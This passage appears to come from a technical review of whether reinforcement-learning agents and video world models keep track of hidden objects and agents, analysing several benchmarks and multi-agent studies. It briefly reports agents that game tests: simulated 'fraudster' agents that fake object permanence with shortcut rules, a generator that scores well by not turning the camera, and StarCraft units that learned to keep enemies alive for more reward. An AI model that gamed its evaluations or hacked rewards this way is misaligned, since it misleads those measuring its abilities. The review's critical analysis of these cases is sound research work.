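| Dreamer-v3, trained on some of both | 6.5 / 7.0 | 20.8 / 5.7 | 26.6 / 25.4 |

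Thirty children aged four to seven passed 74% of the tasks they played, most of which hid the ball.

The hole task gives the clearest sign of missing permanence. Dreamer-v3 passed 70% of the tasks when it could see the ball and 6% when it couldn't, although it had practised the visible versions but not the hidden ones. On the rolling task, both Dreamer-v3 agents did far better than chance with a hidden ball. But the agent without memory did about twice as well as they did, so their success isn't evidence that they remembered anything.

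Many failures are just as hard to interpret. The Dreamer-v3 agent trained on visible versions passed only 18% of the basic tasks, such as walking up a ramp to a ball in plain view, while the random agent passed 34%. An agent that can't reliably reach a visible ball will miss hidden ones for reasons other than memory. These were also small agents from 2024, trained for at most 10 million steps, so their results don't show what reward can teach in general.

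A newer test has the same problem. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) gave five general-purpose robot policies a brief view of a ball under one of two raised mugs. The mugs then dropped, and the robot had to lift the one hiding the ball. The best policies succeeded in 0.3% of 1,000 scenes. Guru and colleagues attribute this to the policies' inability to handle past observations, which would mean that the test found no memory and can't show whether memory leads to permanence. But a robot that lifted either mug at random would be right half the time, so these policies must rarely have lifted a mug, and forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

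### Going where it was last seen

Successes need as much scrutiny as failures, because an agent can pass many cup and hole tasks by walking to the place where it last saw the ball and searching from there. To do this, it has to remember the place, but not that the ball still exists.

This rule fails on some rolling tasks that include a blackout, in which the screen goes dark while the ball is still midway between the two sides and the ball is out of sight when the picture returns. The agent has to infer the ball's location from its direction of travel or from which wall could hide it. The rule "go behind the largest wall" solves many of these tasks, but it fails on the cups, where the walls are equally wide, and on the holes, which have no walls. Voudouris and colleagues therefore use the tasks together, but an agent could in principle learn both rules and pass many tasks of each type.

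Such an agent is hard to detect by statistical analysis of its test results. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) split into two teams. One team invented 30 simulated agents with known abilities and weaknesses and generated their results on O-PIAAGETS. The other saw only the results and tried to infer each agent's abilities, using features of the tasks such as how long the ball stayed hidden. The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly but failed to spot the "fraudsters", which imitated permanence with rules such as heading for the last place they had seen the reward.

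In the warehouse, a robot following that rule would find a colleague who had stopped behind the shelf, so it would look as capable as a robot that represented the hidden colleague as still there. The two robots would behave differently only if the colleague kept walking.

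## How learned world models lose track of who is who

A world model that generates video has to generate an image when the camera turns back to a shelf it showed earlier, so errors in the model's memory are visible in the video. V-JEPA 2 does not generate video, so researchers need a special test to detect when it loses track of an object such as a ball.

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these errors with a cat that jumps from a bedroom floor onto the bed while the camera is turned away. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed. A model may instead keep the cat in view throughout, or show it missing, still on the floor, somewhere unexpected or in two places at once. *Memobench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also counts cases of "identity drift", in which the target comes back as something else. The table applies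 these failures to the colleague behind the shelf.

| What the video shows | Demand on memory that fails |
|---|---|
| The colleague never leaves the picture, because the camera barely turns or drags them along | None is tested |
| The colleague never comes back | Retention |
| The colleague comes back in the old position, still holding the parcel | Updating |
| The colleague comes back somewhere they couldn't have reached | Updating |
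| Two copies of the colleague come back | Adding or removing individuals |
| Somebody or something else comes back | Re-identification |

The robot has to recognize worker A, while a generator has the reverse task of drawing A and nobody else. The video doesn't always show why an error happened. A model that has forgotten A may draw a new worker because warehouses usually contain workers. This looks like a failure of re-identification, although the model failed at retention.

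### Why frame error barely penalises these failures

Most video world models learn by predicting frames, or compressed versions of them, and adding up the error over the whole picture. In a frame of 384 × 672 pixels, a distant person who fills a patch of 24 × 24 pixels covers 0.22% of the picture. A model that leaves this person out can still get the other 99.78% right. Swapping two people in the same uniform may add even less error, since they differ in only a few pixels.

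Squared error can even be lower when a model leaves somebody out. Let d be the total squared error over the pixels a missing person covers, and suppose the colleague is equally likely to emerge from any of three exits. Drawing nobody gives an error of d. Drawing the colleague at one exit gives no error a third of the time and 2d otherwise, because the picture then shows a person at the wrong exit and omits one at the right exit. The average is 4d/3, which is worse than drawing nobody. The lowest average error, 2d/3, comes from drawing a faint copy of the colleague at every exit, with a third of the normal contrast. Diffusion models draw one sample instead of an average, so they don't have to produce these faint copies. But their training also adds up squared errors over the picture, so a person who covers few pixels still adds little to the training loss.

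*WorldCast* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) provides direct evidence of this from the shooting game Counter-Strike 2. The model's training puts extra weight on errors at visible players, especially small ones. Removing that weight improved the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, from 15.54 to 15.71 decibels. But the share of visible players drawn within one body width of their correct positions fell from 76% to 69%. In a separate test, cutting off the model's information about the other players reduced that share from 76% to zero, while PSNR fell only from 15.54 to 15.34 decibels, or about 5% more squared error.

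A model trained on frame error can still learn to track hidden things, as FloWM did in a room where blocks constantly left view and came back. Things leave and return less often in ordinary video, and in most frames the model can predict a person well by continuing the last few images. Lu and colleagues found that none of the systems they examined had a published training objective that directly supervises what happened out of view.

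### Turning the camera away and back

Lu and colleagues used their benchmark, WRBench, to test 23 video generators on 9,600 videos. WRBench has 25 kinds of scene, each with four versions of an event that differ in whether an object moves and whether it changes in place, for example by folding or tipping over. The prompt describes the event and the camera movement, but not what should be visible when the camera returns. Some generators received only this prompt, while others also received camera controls, a source video or a 3D record of the scene.

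A vision-language model first checks that the object was hidden for a meaningful interval, came back into view and is clear enough to judge. If so, a second model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the object's position and state match the event. The score is the average probability that the second model gives to the correct answers, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the videos were right. Only 2,073 videos, or 22%, passed the first check.

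Without this check, a generator could score well by ignoring the instruction to turn the camera. The cat would jump onto the bed in plain view, and the last frame would show it in the right place. Hailuo 2.3, which receives only text, had the best state score of all 23 models while the object was visible, but only 6.3% of its videos contained a return that could be judged. The table compares it with seven other models.

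| Model | Videos with a judgeable return | State while visible | State on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen3C | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World 14B | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| LiveWorld | 39.6% | 0.541 | 0.600 |
| HyDRA | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 14 billion parameters | 18.2% | 0.530 | 0.621 |
| Wan-Fun 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 13.8% | 0.513 | 0.657 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |
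| WanX2.1 Turbo | 1.0% | 0.651 | 0.777 |

WanX2.1 Turbo has the highest score on return of any model in the benchmark, but the score comes from the 1% of its videos that passed the check. A video fails the check if the camera never turns, but also if an object vanishes for good, which is the plainest failure of retention. The scores on return therefore cover only objects that came back in recognisable form, and overstate how well the models remember.

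Lu and colleagues conclude that when an object comes back into view, the models tend to resume it in the state it was in when the camera turned away. Their best evidence is that, across models, the state score on return was 0.068 lower when the object changed in place and 0.038 higher when it moved. Gen3C, which keeps a 3D record of the scene, scored 0.711 on events with movement and 0.559 on changes in place. Its record helps it redraw surfaces it has seen, but can't supply a change that happened while the camera was elsewhere. In the warehouse, this model might do better with a colleague who walked to the bench than with one who sat down behind the shelf.

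Models also fail in ways other than resuming the old state. LiveWorld, which simulates unseen regions separately, sometimes brought the subject back as a duplicate. HyDRA, whose training included objects leaving and re-entering view, tended to revert to the kind of scenes it had trained on and scored lowest of all 23 models on return.

The scores also don't isolate forgetting, because some of the errors on return may have started before the camera turned away. In 14 of the 23 models, the state score was higher on return than while the object was visible, which means these models often get the event wrong even in plain view. The two scores cover different sets of videos, so the difference doesn't mean that hiding an object helps.

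Larger models showed no visible gain in the ability the benchmark was built to measure. When the Wan-Fun 2.1 family grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, judgeable returns became more common, but the state score on return fell from 0.66 to 0.62. In a second pair from the same family, it fell from 0.664 to 0.649. These drops are too small to show that size hurts. If each model made 500 videos, as Lu and colleagues' counts for another model imply, the first comparison rests on about 69 returns for the small model and 91 for the large one. The large model's returns may also include harder cases that the small one never attempted.

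The automatic scores match human judgments reasonably well. When comparing the returned state, human judges preferred the video with the worse automatic score in eight of 136 pairs.

### Counting what comes back

Unlike WRBench, MemoBench has recordings of what should have happened. Chen and colleagues start from 360 real or rendered clips and have ten models recreate them from the first frame, a text prompt and, where the model accepts one, a camera path. In the 196 rendered clips, an animated figure typically follows a path while the viewer turns away and back. The 164 real clips show physical processes, such as salt dissolving or a candle burning, which continue while the camera points elsewhere. Hidden intervals are short, averaging 113 frames, or just under two seconds, even in the rendered clips with a full U-turn.

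For one model, LingBot-World, Chen and colleagues sorted the failures by type. One video can have several.

| Failure | Rendered clips | Real clips |
|---|---|---|
| Object vanishes | 85 | 15 |
| Identity drift | 49 | 83 |
| State resets | 5 | 2 |
| Object jumps to another place | 54 | 13 |
| Invented background | 131 | 57 |
| Camera drifts off its path | 72 | 35 |

On real footage, identity drift was the most frequent failure and affected about half of the clips. But the targets in that footage are mostly materials and household objects, so the model usually had to keep one object, such as a candle, recognizable rather than tell two similar objects apart. The rendered clips are closer to the warehouse because their targets move around. In those clips, the model lost the target more often than it changed the target's identity.

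State resets, the category closest to WRBench's main finding, are almost absent. The two results may be compatible, since a half-burnt candle that comes back looking like a different candle could count as identity drift. WRBench also has only about 30 judgeable returns from each of the two LingBot-World versions it tested. Still, the scarcity of state resets is a reason to doubt that every model fails mainly by resuming the old state.

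MemoBench's main metric, the Object Reappearance Score, can't show whether the object that returns is the one that left, because a different object that fits the same description would also count as a success. A detector looks for anything matching the target's description, such as "silver robot", in the frames where the target should be back in view. The score is the share of those frames in which it finds a match, multiplied by its average confidence. No model scored above 0.6, so the models often failed even to bring back something that fitted the description.

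Reappearance scores can be misleading, as an experiment with the model Wan2.2 shows. Chen and colleagues ran its 14-billion-parameter version on 50 clips, with and without the opening image. Without the image, the model had no information about what the specific target looked like beyond the text prompt, yet its reappearance score rose from 0.21 to 0.53. Its pixel accuracy fell from 13.6 decibels to 8.9. The prompt was enough for the model to draw a suitable object, but not to recreate the one in the recording.

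A camera that doesn't move also raises the score. LTX-Video came third with 0.33, largely because it kept the target in view throughout. Chen and colleagues therefore looked separately at clips where the camera should turn by at least 90° in total. Stable Virtual Camera followed the camera path best on these clips, scoring 92 out of 100, but its reappearance score was only 0.012. LingBot-World scored 75 for following the path and 0.281 for reappearance.

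### When somebody else controls what returns

In these tests, the prompt or the opening image determines what the hidden object does, but in a world with several players, another person controls it. If player B turns left while out of A's view, nothing in A's earlier frames reveals the turn. To draw B correctly later, the model has to keep track of B's control inputs and use them when it generates A's view.

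Two such world models, Solaris and Gamma-World, generate all the players' views together so that information can pass between the views. *MultiWorldBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both models and a single-player version of Solaris on 495 cases in the block-building game Minecraft. It also scored the real game engine the same way, as a reference. The table gives some of the ten measures, each out of 100.

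| Measure | Cases | Game engine | Gamma-World | Solaris | Solaris, single-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A player's movement looks right in both views | 20 | 100.00 | 44.40 | 75.00 | 0.00 |
| A change to a block agrees in both views | 120 | 86.67 | 36.67 | 32.50 | 8.33 |
| The change is still there when the other player returns | 50 | 86.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| A building keeps its identity | 20 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
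| Average of all ten measures | 495 | 91.69 | 21.39 | 20.88 | 10.06 |

Generating the views together clearly helps while the players can see what is happening, but it doesn't help much once something leaves view. In the third test, one player places or destroys a block and the other later turns back to look. The scores of 8, 2 and 6 correspond to four, one and three successes out of 50, so the differences between the systems mean little. Gamma-World's average of 21.39 comes mostly from its navigation score of 52.84. It scored 3.04 on revisiting places.

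Some of these failures aren't caused by poor memory. Xu and colleagues note that the model sometimes fails to make the requested change, or to turn the camera far enough for the block to leave view. WRBench would exclude many such videos from its score on return, but MultiWorldBench counts them as failures. MultiWorldBench's persistence score therefore measures whether a whole sequence of actions works, and you can't tell from a low score which step went wrong.

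In the identity test, one player sees a building and turns away, the building stays out of both players' views for 3.5 seconds, and then the other player turns towards it. The model has to carry the building's appearance from one player's view to the other's, and no system did so in any of the 20 cases. None of the benchmark's ten measures checks whether a player who leaves view comes back as the same player. In the test of players' movement, the moving player stays visible to the other throughout. The benchmark therefore gives strong evidence that these systems lose track of places and changes to places, but it doesn't directly test whether they confuse players.

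### Sending positions instead of remembering them

Two other systems keep the players' positions outside the video generator. Po, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGen*, did this for the shooting game Doom. Their shared memory consists of a floor plan made of line segments and a pose for each active player:

$$p_t = (x_t, y_t, \theta_t),$$

where x and y give the player's position and θ the direction they are facing. Every player has a separate copy of the video generator. At each step, the system traces rays from the player's pose to find the distances to the walls, and looks up which other players should be visible. The generator draws the next frame from this information, the recent frames and the player's action. A small network then estimates how far the player has moved or turned, and writes the new pose to the shared memory.

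When a player dies, the system removes their pose, and when they re-enter the game, it adds the pose again.

Po and colleagues compared MultiGen with a "split-screen" model that generates both views together without a shared memory. A vision-language model judged whether the opponent appeared in each generated frame and in the corresponding real frame. When an opponent should have been visible, MultiGen showed one 65.1% of the time and the split-screen model 44.6%. When they did show an opponent, they were correct 88.1% and 86.9% of the time, respectively. The shared poses therefore helped mainly by reducing the number of missing opponents. MultiGen still missed about a third of the opponents it should have shown, and it was trained and tested on only one map.

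WorldCast, the Counter-Strike 2 system, runs a separate program on each player's machine. Once per second of video, each program publishes its own player's position, facing direction, controls and weapon. The other programs project this record into their own camera's view, which gives the generator the player's place in the picture. They also check whether a wall hides the player. When Ye and colleagues turned this check off, the share of drawn people who matched no real player rose from 8% to 42%, because the model drew people who should have been hidden.

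Ye and colleagues compared WorldCast with two models that generate all views together. One used the design of Solaris, retrained on the same data with the same underlying video model. All three received the players' true positions. WorldCast drew 81.7% of visible players in the right place, the Solaris design 5.6% and the other model 7.4%. (Ye and colleagues trained each model once and didn't score the released version of Solaris.)

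Forgetting can't explain why the other two models failed, because they received everyone's position as input. However, these inputs were separate and not linked to any part of the picture. When Ye and colleagues gave WorldCast the positions in a similar form, it scored 9.3%, compared with 76.3% for the full version after the same amount of training. An accurate record of a hidden player is therefore of little use if the generator can't determine where to draw them.

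Outside this test, WorldCast has no game engine to supply the true positions, so each program estimates its own player's position from the video that it has generated. One part of the network estimates the displacement Δ since the last estimate, and another recognises the place on the map, A. The program averages the two results:

$$p_f = \tfrac12\,(p_{f-1} + \Delta_f) + \tfrac12\,A_f$$

If every displacement is wrong by the same small amount b and the place is always right, the position error settles at b. At four estimates per second, adding up displacements alone would produce an error of 240b after a minute. If the network once gets the place wrong by 10 metres, the position estimate jumps by 5 metres, but the error then halves with each new estimate.

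In ten-second tests of a faster version, replacing the true positions with these estimates lowered the share of players drawn in the right place only from 89.7% to 83.0%. This score counts players as correctly placed if they appear where their own programs estimate them to be, so it measures agreement between the programs. After a minute, the median position error relative to the recorded game had grown to 2.64 body widths, about 1.6 metres. Part of that error may come from the generated video drifting away from the recording.

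### What the explicit records leave unsolved

Both systems use ordinary data structures to retain information and keep the list of individuals. Their records resemble the object files of Structured World Belief, but without data association. Each program in WorldCast writes only its own player's record, so the system never has to work out which player a record belongs to. These systems are strong evidence that explicit records help a generator, but they provide no evidence that a model can learn to form such records from observations.

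The shared records in WorldCast also include the other player's actual controls, which a viewing agent usually lacks, so WorldCast does not need a policy model like the warehouse robot's π. The warehouse equivalent would be a tag on every worker that reports their position and movements. A robot without such tags would still have to infer where the colleague went, and then decide who had come back.

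The generator has to fill in whatever the designers leave out of the shared memory. Po and colleagues report that textures and small objects can change when a player returns to a place, because the floor plan doesn't include them. Ye and colleagues added a shared store of past frames to keep the scenery consistent. The store gave no advantage over a model trained without it in the first 30 seconds, but after that it raised PSNR from 12.96 to 14.16 decibels.

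Neither system's tests show whether the right person comes back into view. MultiGen's judge checks only that an opponent is present. WorldCast gives its generator each player's team and identity, but its score checks only that someone is standing in the right place, so drawing one player's face and uniform on another would not lower the score.

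## Whether remembering hidden agents improves decisions

Remembering hidden agents helps a policy only if it changes the policy's actions. Suppose the warehouse robot loses 5 points for the delay when it passes an exit slowly, and 100 points if it passes at full speed and the colleague steps out. Full speed is better whenever the chance of the colleague stepping out is below 5%. If that chance averages 10%, a robot without memory always slows down and loses 5 points per pass.

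A robot with memory can tell the passes apart. If it estimates the chance at 2% on four passes out of five and 42% on the fifth, it drives fast on the four, slows down on the fifth, and loses 2.6 points on average. With a weaker memory, it might estimate 6% on four passes and 26% on the fifth. These predictions are still better than a constant 10%, but the robot slows down every time and gains nothing from them.

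### Winning at StarCraft without a memory

Sceptics can point to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, long a standard benchmark for cooperative agents. It consists of 14 small StarCraft II battles against the game's built-in AI. Each unit is a separate agent with a limited line of sight, so it can lose track of enemies and allies.

In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) trained units that had no memory. A small feed-forward network chose each unit's action from its current observation. Over ten runs, the median win rate was at least 96% in nine of the 14 battles and between 78% and 91% in four others. It was 0% in the remaining battle because the units had learned that keeping their enemies alive earned more reward than killing them, not because they lacked memory.

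Memory can add at most one percentage point to the win rate of a team that already wins 99% of its battles without it. Information about hidden enemies didn't help during training either. The algorithm also trains a critic, a network that estimates future reward and isn't used in battle. A critic that received the full game state, including invisible enemies, gave slightly worse results than one that received only the units' combined observations. In two of the harder battles, the version with the full state learned much more slowly and often failed.

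In 2022, Ellis and colleagues found that a policy given only the number of steps elapsed, with no information about the enemy, could win a fair share of the games in many of these battles. Their replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the units' types and starting positions, and an optional version also hides some enemies from units that would otherwise see them. The 2021 results therefore show that the original battles needed little memory, but they are weak evidence about games where the enemy is less predictable.

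### Memory kept outside the network

A policy without memory can still store information in its surroundings. In 1999, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave an agent a few external bits that it could set with its actions and read as part of its observations. The policy itself used only the current observation.

An agent's own position can serve the same purpose. If the robot sees the colleague turn left behind the shelf, it can move to the right-hand side of the aisle and wait. When it has to choose an exit, it only needs to see which side of the aisle it is on. The two histories that looked the same within a fixed window of observations now end in different views.

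A robot can store only a little information by choosing where to stand. To record which of two exits each of three colleagues is near, it would need eight distinguishable places to stand, and it would lose the record whenever it had to move. But even this limited storage can make experiments harder to interpret. If a memoryless agent does nearly as well as a recurrent one, hidden agents may not matter in that task, or the memoryless agent may be storing the information some other way, such as in its position.

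### Two older tests

A full game of StarCraft hides more than a small battle does, because whole armies can stay out of sight for minutes. In 2018, Synnaeve and colleagues built a "defogger" for the earlier game StarCraft: Brood War. Its network combined convolutional layers with a recurrent state to predict the current and near-future locations of each type of unit, including hidden ones, from what one player had seen so far. They trained it on recorded games between humans, which supply the true positions.

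A bot that played by hand-written rules won more often against several strong rival bots when it used the defogger's predictions of enemy units. This is evidence that estimates of hidden units can improve play. It doesn't isolate the value of remembering particular units, because the defogger had also learned what armies human players usually build and could predict units that nobody had scouted.

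A year later, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and tested whether their skills carried over to other tasks. In the object-counting test, the agent stood still while boxes moved left or right and disappeared behind walls. A small classifier then predicted from the agent's recurrent state how many boxes had gone each way. In another test, which measured memory for places, the agent had to find a box, lock it and return to where it had started.

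The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better at locking and returning than agents pretrained to look for novel situations, but no better at counting. Long practice against opponents who hide had apparently not taught them to keep count of what was out of sight. A seeker that loses a hider can go and look for it, so the game may never have rewarded counting.

### Teammates who come and go

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never practised with. In *open* ad hoc teamwork, teammates can also join or leave without notice. If the agent's view is limited too, a teammate who disappears may only be out of view or may have left the team, and the agent has to act before it finds out which.

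Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, extend the belief state to cover the state of the world, which teammates exist, and each teammate's *type*, meaning whatever determines how that teammate behaves. The belief update has the same parts as the one for the colleague behind the shelf, but the transition function can also add and remove teammates, and the policy model depends on each teammate's type.

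No network can compute this update exactly in a large game, so Rahman and colleagues tried three approximations. The most explicit one uses particles and a fixed list of every agent that could appear. For each agent on the list, a particle records whether that agent currently exists, a vector for its state, a vector for its type, and its last action. An unseen teammate therefore has the same kind of entry as a visible one. If the particles that mark that teammate as existing hold 70% of the total weight, the estimated probability that the teammate is still there is 70%.

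The method resamples and reweights its particles much as Structured World Belief does. Between those two steps, it updates each particle by first estimating what the teammates just did, then using those actions to estimate which teammates still exist and where they are, and finally revising their types.

The other two approximations use recurrent networks. An autoencoder keeps one vector per teammate, and a decoder must recover the teammates' states and actions from it. A variational autoencoder keeps a probability distribution over such vectors and draws samples from it. All three methods have access to the true state during training but not afterwards.

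### How a hidden teammate enters the decision

To choose an action, the agent scores the whole team's joint action as a sum of terms for individuals and pairs:

$$Q(a) = \sum_{j} Q_j(a_j) + \sum_{j \neq k} Q_{jk}(a_j, a_k)$$

A graph neural network, which can handle a changing number of team members, computes these terms. The agent doesn't know what its teammates are about to do, so it averages the sum over the actions it predicts for them. A hidden teammate affects the decision mainly through its predicted action. If the agent knows that the teammate exists but predicts the wrong action, the sum includes a term for that teammate, but the term's value is wrong.

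In one of the three test games, Penalised Cooperative Navigation, two players must stand on two destinations at the same time to earn 1 point, and the agent loses 0.2 if it arrives while the other destination is empty. The destinations are often far apart on the 12 × 12 grid, and the agent sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. Let p be the chance that a teammate is covering the other destination. If waiting earns nothing, the agent should step onto a destination when p − 0.2(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/6. Believing that a teammate exists somewhere isn't enough to determine whether p is that high.

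The other games are Level-Based Foraging, where players collect objects together, and Wolfpack, where they hunt prey. The table gives average returns over eight seeds. In each cell, the first number is for team sizes not used in training, and the second is for teammates whose behaviour the agent had not encountered in training.

| Agent | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.99 / 0.80 | 27.4 / 23.3 | 0.64 / 0.17 |
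| Autoencoder | 0.88 / 0.76 | 25.6 / 23.8 | 0.96 / 0.24 |
| Recurrent types, no reconstruction | 1.03 / 0.77 | 23.2 / 21.3 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
| 10 particles | 0.75 / 0.61 | 19.7 / 18.1 | 0.02 / 0.02 |
| 5 particles | 0.73 / 0.63 | 19.1 / 15.9 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| 1 particle | 0.57 / 0.61 | 14.7 / 12.9 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| DVRL (particles, no teammate model) | 1.12 / 0.07 | 20.3 / 19.3 | 0.59 / −0.11 |
| PPO (no memory) | 0.95 / 0.03 | 20.1 / 18.4 | 0.42 / −0.24 |

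In foraging with familiar kinds of teammates, the memoryless agent did about as well as the best agents with memory. In navigation, where the information needed to choose the best action is usually out of view, the autoencoder got more than twice as much reward as the memoryless agent. These results fit the idea that memory helps when the best action depends on what is hidden.

But memory alone didn't help. In navigation, the agent with recurrent types but no training to reconstruct the state scored 0.10, less than the 0.42 of the agent with no memory. DVRL has a memory, but it also collapsed with unfamiliar teammates in foraging, so the memoryless agent's collapse with them isn't evidence for memory either. Neither agent had a way to predict what its teammates would do.

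### Knowing who is there is not enough

Rahman and colleagues also tested the accuracy of each belief model by replaying one recorded episode of each game through it and comparing its estimates with the truth. The particle methods were clearly the best at estimating which teammates existed, yet they earned the lowest returns. Accuracy in predicting teammates' actions tracked returns more closely than the other measures did. Accuracy about the state mattered most in navigation, where the autoencoder led.

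This suggests that in the warehouse, knowing who is behind the shelf helps the robot little unless it can also estimate where they are and what they will do. But the evidence is a correlation across a handful of methods, and each measurement uses a single episode. The particle method may also have failed for a reason unrelated to what it remembered. It trains more separate networks than the other methods, and Rahman and colleagues suspect that it needed more experience and more particles. Structured World Belief earned higher returns with more particles in its own games, so these results aren't evidence against particle methods in general.

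### Training a model to fill in the missing state

The gap between the autoencoders and the agent without reconstruction suggests that training a memory on the true state as well as on reward helps. Two studies from 2025 go further and train the belief model separately.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) prepares an agent for unfamiliar teammates by alternating two kinds of training. The first trains a teammate that the current agent handles badly but that a better partner could work with. The second trains the agent with that teammate and all the earlier ones. The agent sees everything in most of the tests, but in one, a version of Level-Based Foraging on a 7 × 7 grid, it sees only two cells in each direction.

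The test used a belief model, an LSTM that receives the partial observations and predicts the full state. It learned from recorded games between teams that had trained together. It predicted a hidden teammate's position correctly about 36% of the time and hidden food about 42%, compared with about 9% for random guesses. The agent with the belief model earned an average return of 0.89 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.90), compared with 0.75 (0.72 to 0.77) for a version with ordinary recurrent policies.

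A policy can thus be clearly better even when its belief model is wrong about the teammate almost two-thirds of the time. But the test can't show how much of the gain came from remembering the teammate, because both versions have a recurrent memory and the belief model also predicts food, which doesn't move.

The belief model also fixes a problem in training. ROTATE often switches partners partway through an episode, and the new policy cannot use the recurrent state built up by the old one. The belief model avoids this by giving both policies a shared estimate of the world, so some of the gain may come from better training data. One could isolate the value of remembering teammates by removing only the teammate's position from the belief model's output.

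*Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025) trains a belief model before the agents learn to act. The agents first move at random with access to the true state, and a conditional variational autoencoder learns to infer that state from each agent's history. The agents then lose access to the true state and learn to act from their observations and the model's beliefs. Pritz and Leung compared this approach with two recurrent methods that learned from reward alone what to remember, using three seeds per method.

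The pre-trained beliefs led to better final policies in three of the four tasks. In one, an "oracle" in one corner reveals for a single step which of three treasures is real. In another, agents gather treasures scattered over a partly visible grid, and in the third they look for keys and an exit. These tasks hide treasures, keys and unexplored areas, but teammates stay visible, so the results support training a memory on the state but aren't evidence about hidden agents.

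The fourth task is more like the warehouse. Ten agents move on a honeycomb-shaped field, and two of them know which corners give higher rewards. The others could infer this by watching where those two go, but none of the methods learned to do so. Pritz and Leung explain that they had trained their belief model on random movement, which reveals nothing about what an informed agent knows. Likewise, a robot that had only seen people wander about would not recognize that someone carrying a parcel is probably going to the packing bench.

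This method's summary of its beliefs would also cause trouble at the shelf. It draws several samples of the state and averages them, along with their variances. Before anyone visits the oracle, the average lies roughly midway between the possible treasures, where there is no treasure. If a colleague is at the left end of a ten-metre shelf with probability 0.55 and at the right end with probability 0.45, the average position is 4.5 metres along, near the middle of the shelf. A large variance indicates that the estimate is uncertain, but not that the colleague is near one of the two exits.

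### How far away a hidden agent stops mattering

DeWeese and Qu (2025) formalise the sceptical view in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*. They study *locally interdependent* agents, which move at most one unit per step and affect each other's rewards only within a distance R. Agents within a larger distance V can see each other and coordinate, directly or through a chain of other agents.

Two agents that can't see each other are more than V apart. Even if they head straight for each other, the gap shrinks by at most two units per step, so they can't affect each other's rewards for about c = (V − R)/2 steps, rounded down. With V = 41 and R = 1, that is 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for only 12% of its undiscounted value.

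DeWeese and Qu prove that the loss compared with a team that sees everything is at most

$$\beta\,\frac{\gamma^{\,c-1}}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount factor and β depends on γ and on the settings of the planner. The bound covers a whole class of policies, some with memory and some without. When agents can see far enough, then, forgetting those out of view costs little.

The bound is loose, however. With γ = 0.9, β is around 90, and agents need to see about 14 units further to halve the bound. When the view is narrow, memory could still make a large difference within the bound, and DeWeese and Qu built small examples to show how.

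### Agents that keep forgetting why they turned back

In one example, two agents stand on a row of squares and can see one square in each direction. The leftmost square gives 200 points per step and the rightmost gives 50, but the agents lose 500 if they overlap. One agent already occupies the leftmost square. The other heads left for the larger reward, sees that the square is taken and turns back. One step later it can no longer see the first agent, so it turns left again. It keeps going back and forth and never reaches either reward. DeWeese and Qu call this *penalty jittering*.

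Their remedy is a simple memory in which each agent keeps an estimate for every agent it has seen and records when it saw them. When agents meet, they pool their estimates and keep the most recent one for each agent. The group then plans as if the remembered agents were in view, predicts the most likely next state for everyone, and stores that prediction for the next step. It ignores agents beyond a chosen "thinking radius".

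In the example, agents without memory earn 2,000 points in total, all from the agent that never moves. A thinking radius of three squares raises this only to 2,070, because the second agent still forgets once it has gone a little further. A radius of four raises it to 2,328, close to the 2,405 that agents with a full view would earn.

For eight of the examples, the table compares this memory with the better of two memoryless policies. In two further examples, the memory tied with the better memoryless policy.

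| Example | Full view | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents separate for individual rewards, then rejoin | 464.44 | 400.00 | 464.44 |
| Two agents approach the same target and must not collide | 8.85 | −1,087.97 | −201.96 |
| An agent finds its road blocked and must go back | 73.50 | 0.00 | 70.59 |
| Two agents have two goals, one of them occupied | 2,405.00 | 2,000.00 | 2,328.05 |
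| An agent travels out and back to a partner | 200.00 | 140.00 | 200.00 |
| A partner's choice is random | 160.09 | 93.17 | 81.50 |
| An unknown agent is heading for the same goal | 8,748.00 | 8,748.00 | 7,932.59 |
| A partner meets a third agent | 95.66 | 2.70 | 0.00 |

If nothing is random and all agents start in view of one another, the policy with memory approaches the full-view result as its thinking radius and planning horizon grow. Warehouses violate both conditions because people change their minds and new people come in through the loading door. The last three examples, which DeWeese and Qu designed to make the memory misleading, violate them too. All the examples are artificial, so they show how memory can help or mislead but not how often it does either.

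### A partner who has met somebody else

In the last example, two agents start in view of each other and then separate. Each chooses setting 1 or 2 before they can meet again at a central square. There, they earn 50 points per step if both have setting 1, 10 if both have setting 2, and nothing if their settings differ. Each agent can instead go to a safe square, where it earns 1 point per step.

While they are apart, the right-hand agent meets a third agent that the left-hand agent has never seen. Passing it with setting 1 would carry a 500-point penalty, so the right-hand agent switches to setting 2. The left-hand agent remembers the right-hand agent as it was before the switch and expects it to choose setting 1. They meet in the centre with different settings and earn nothing. Agents without memory forget each other, go to their safe squares and score 2.70.

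The left agent's gamble was reasonable, even though its memory was outdated. A match gives a reward of 50 and the safe square gives 1, so, ignoring travel time, going to the centre is worthwhile if the original plan has more than a 2% chance of still holding. The left agent had no reason to think the chance was that low.

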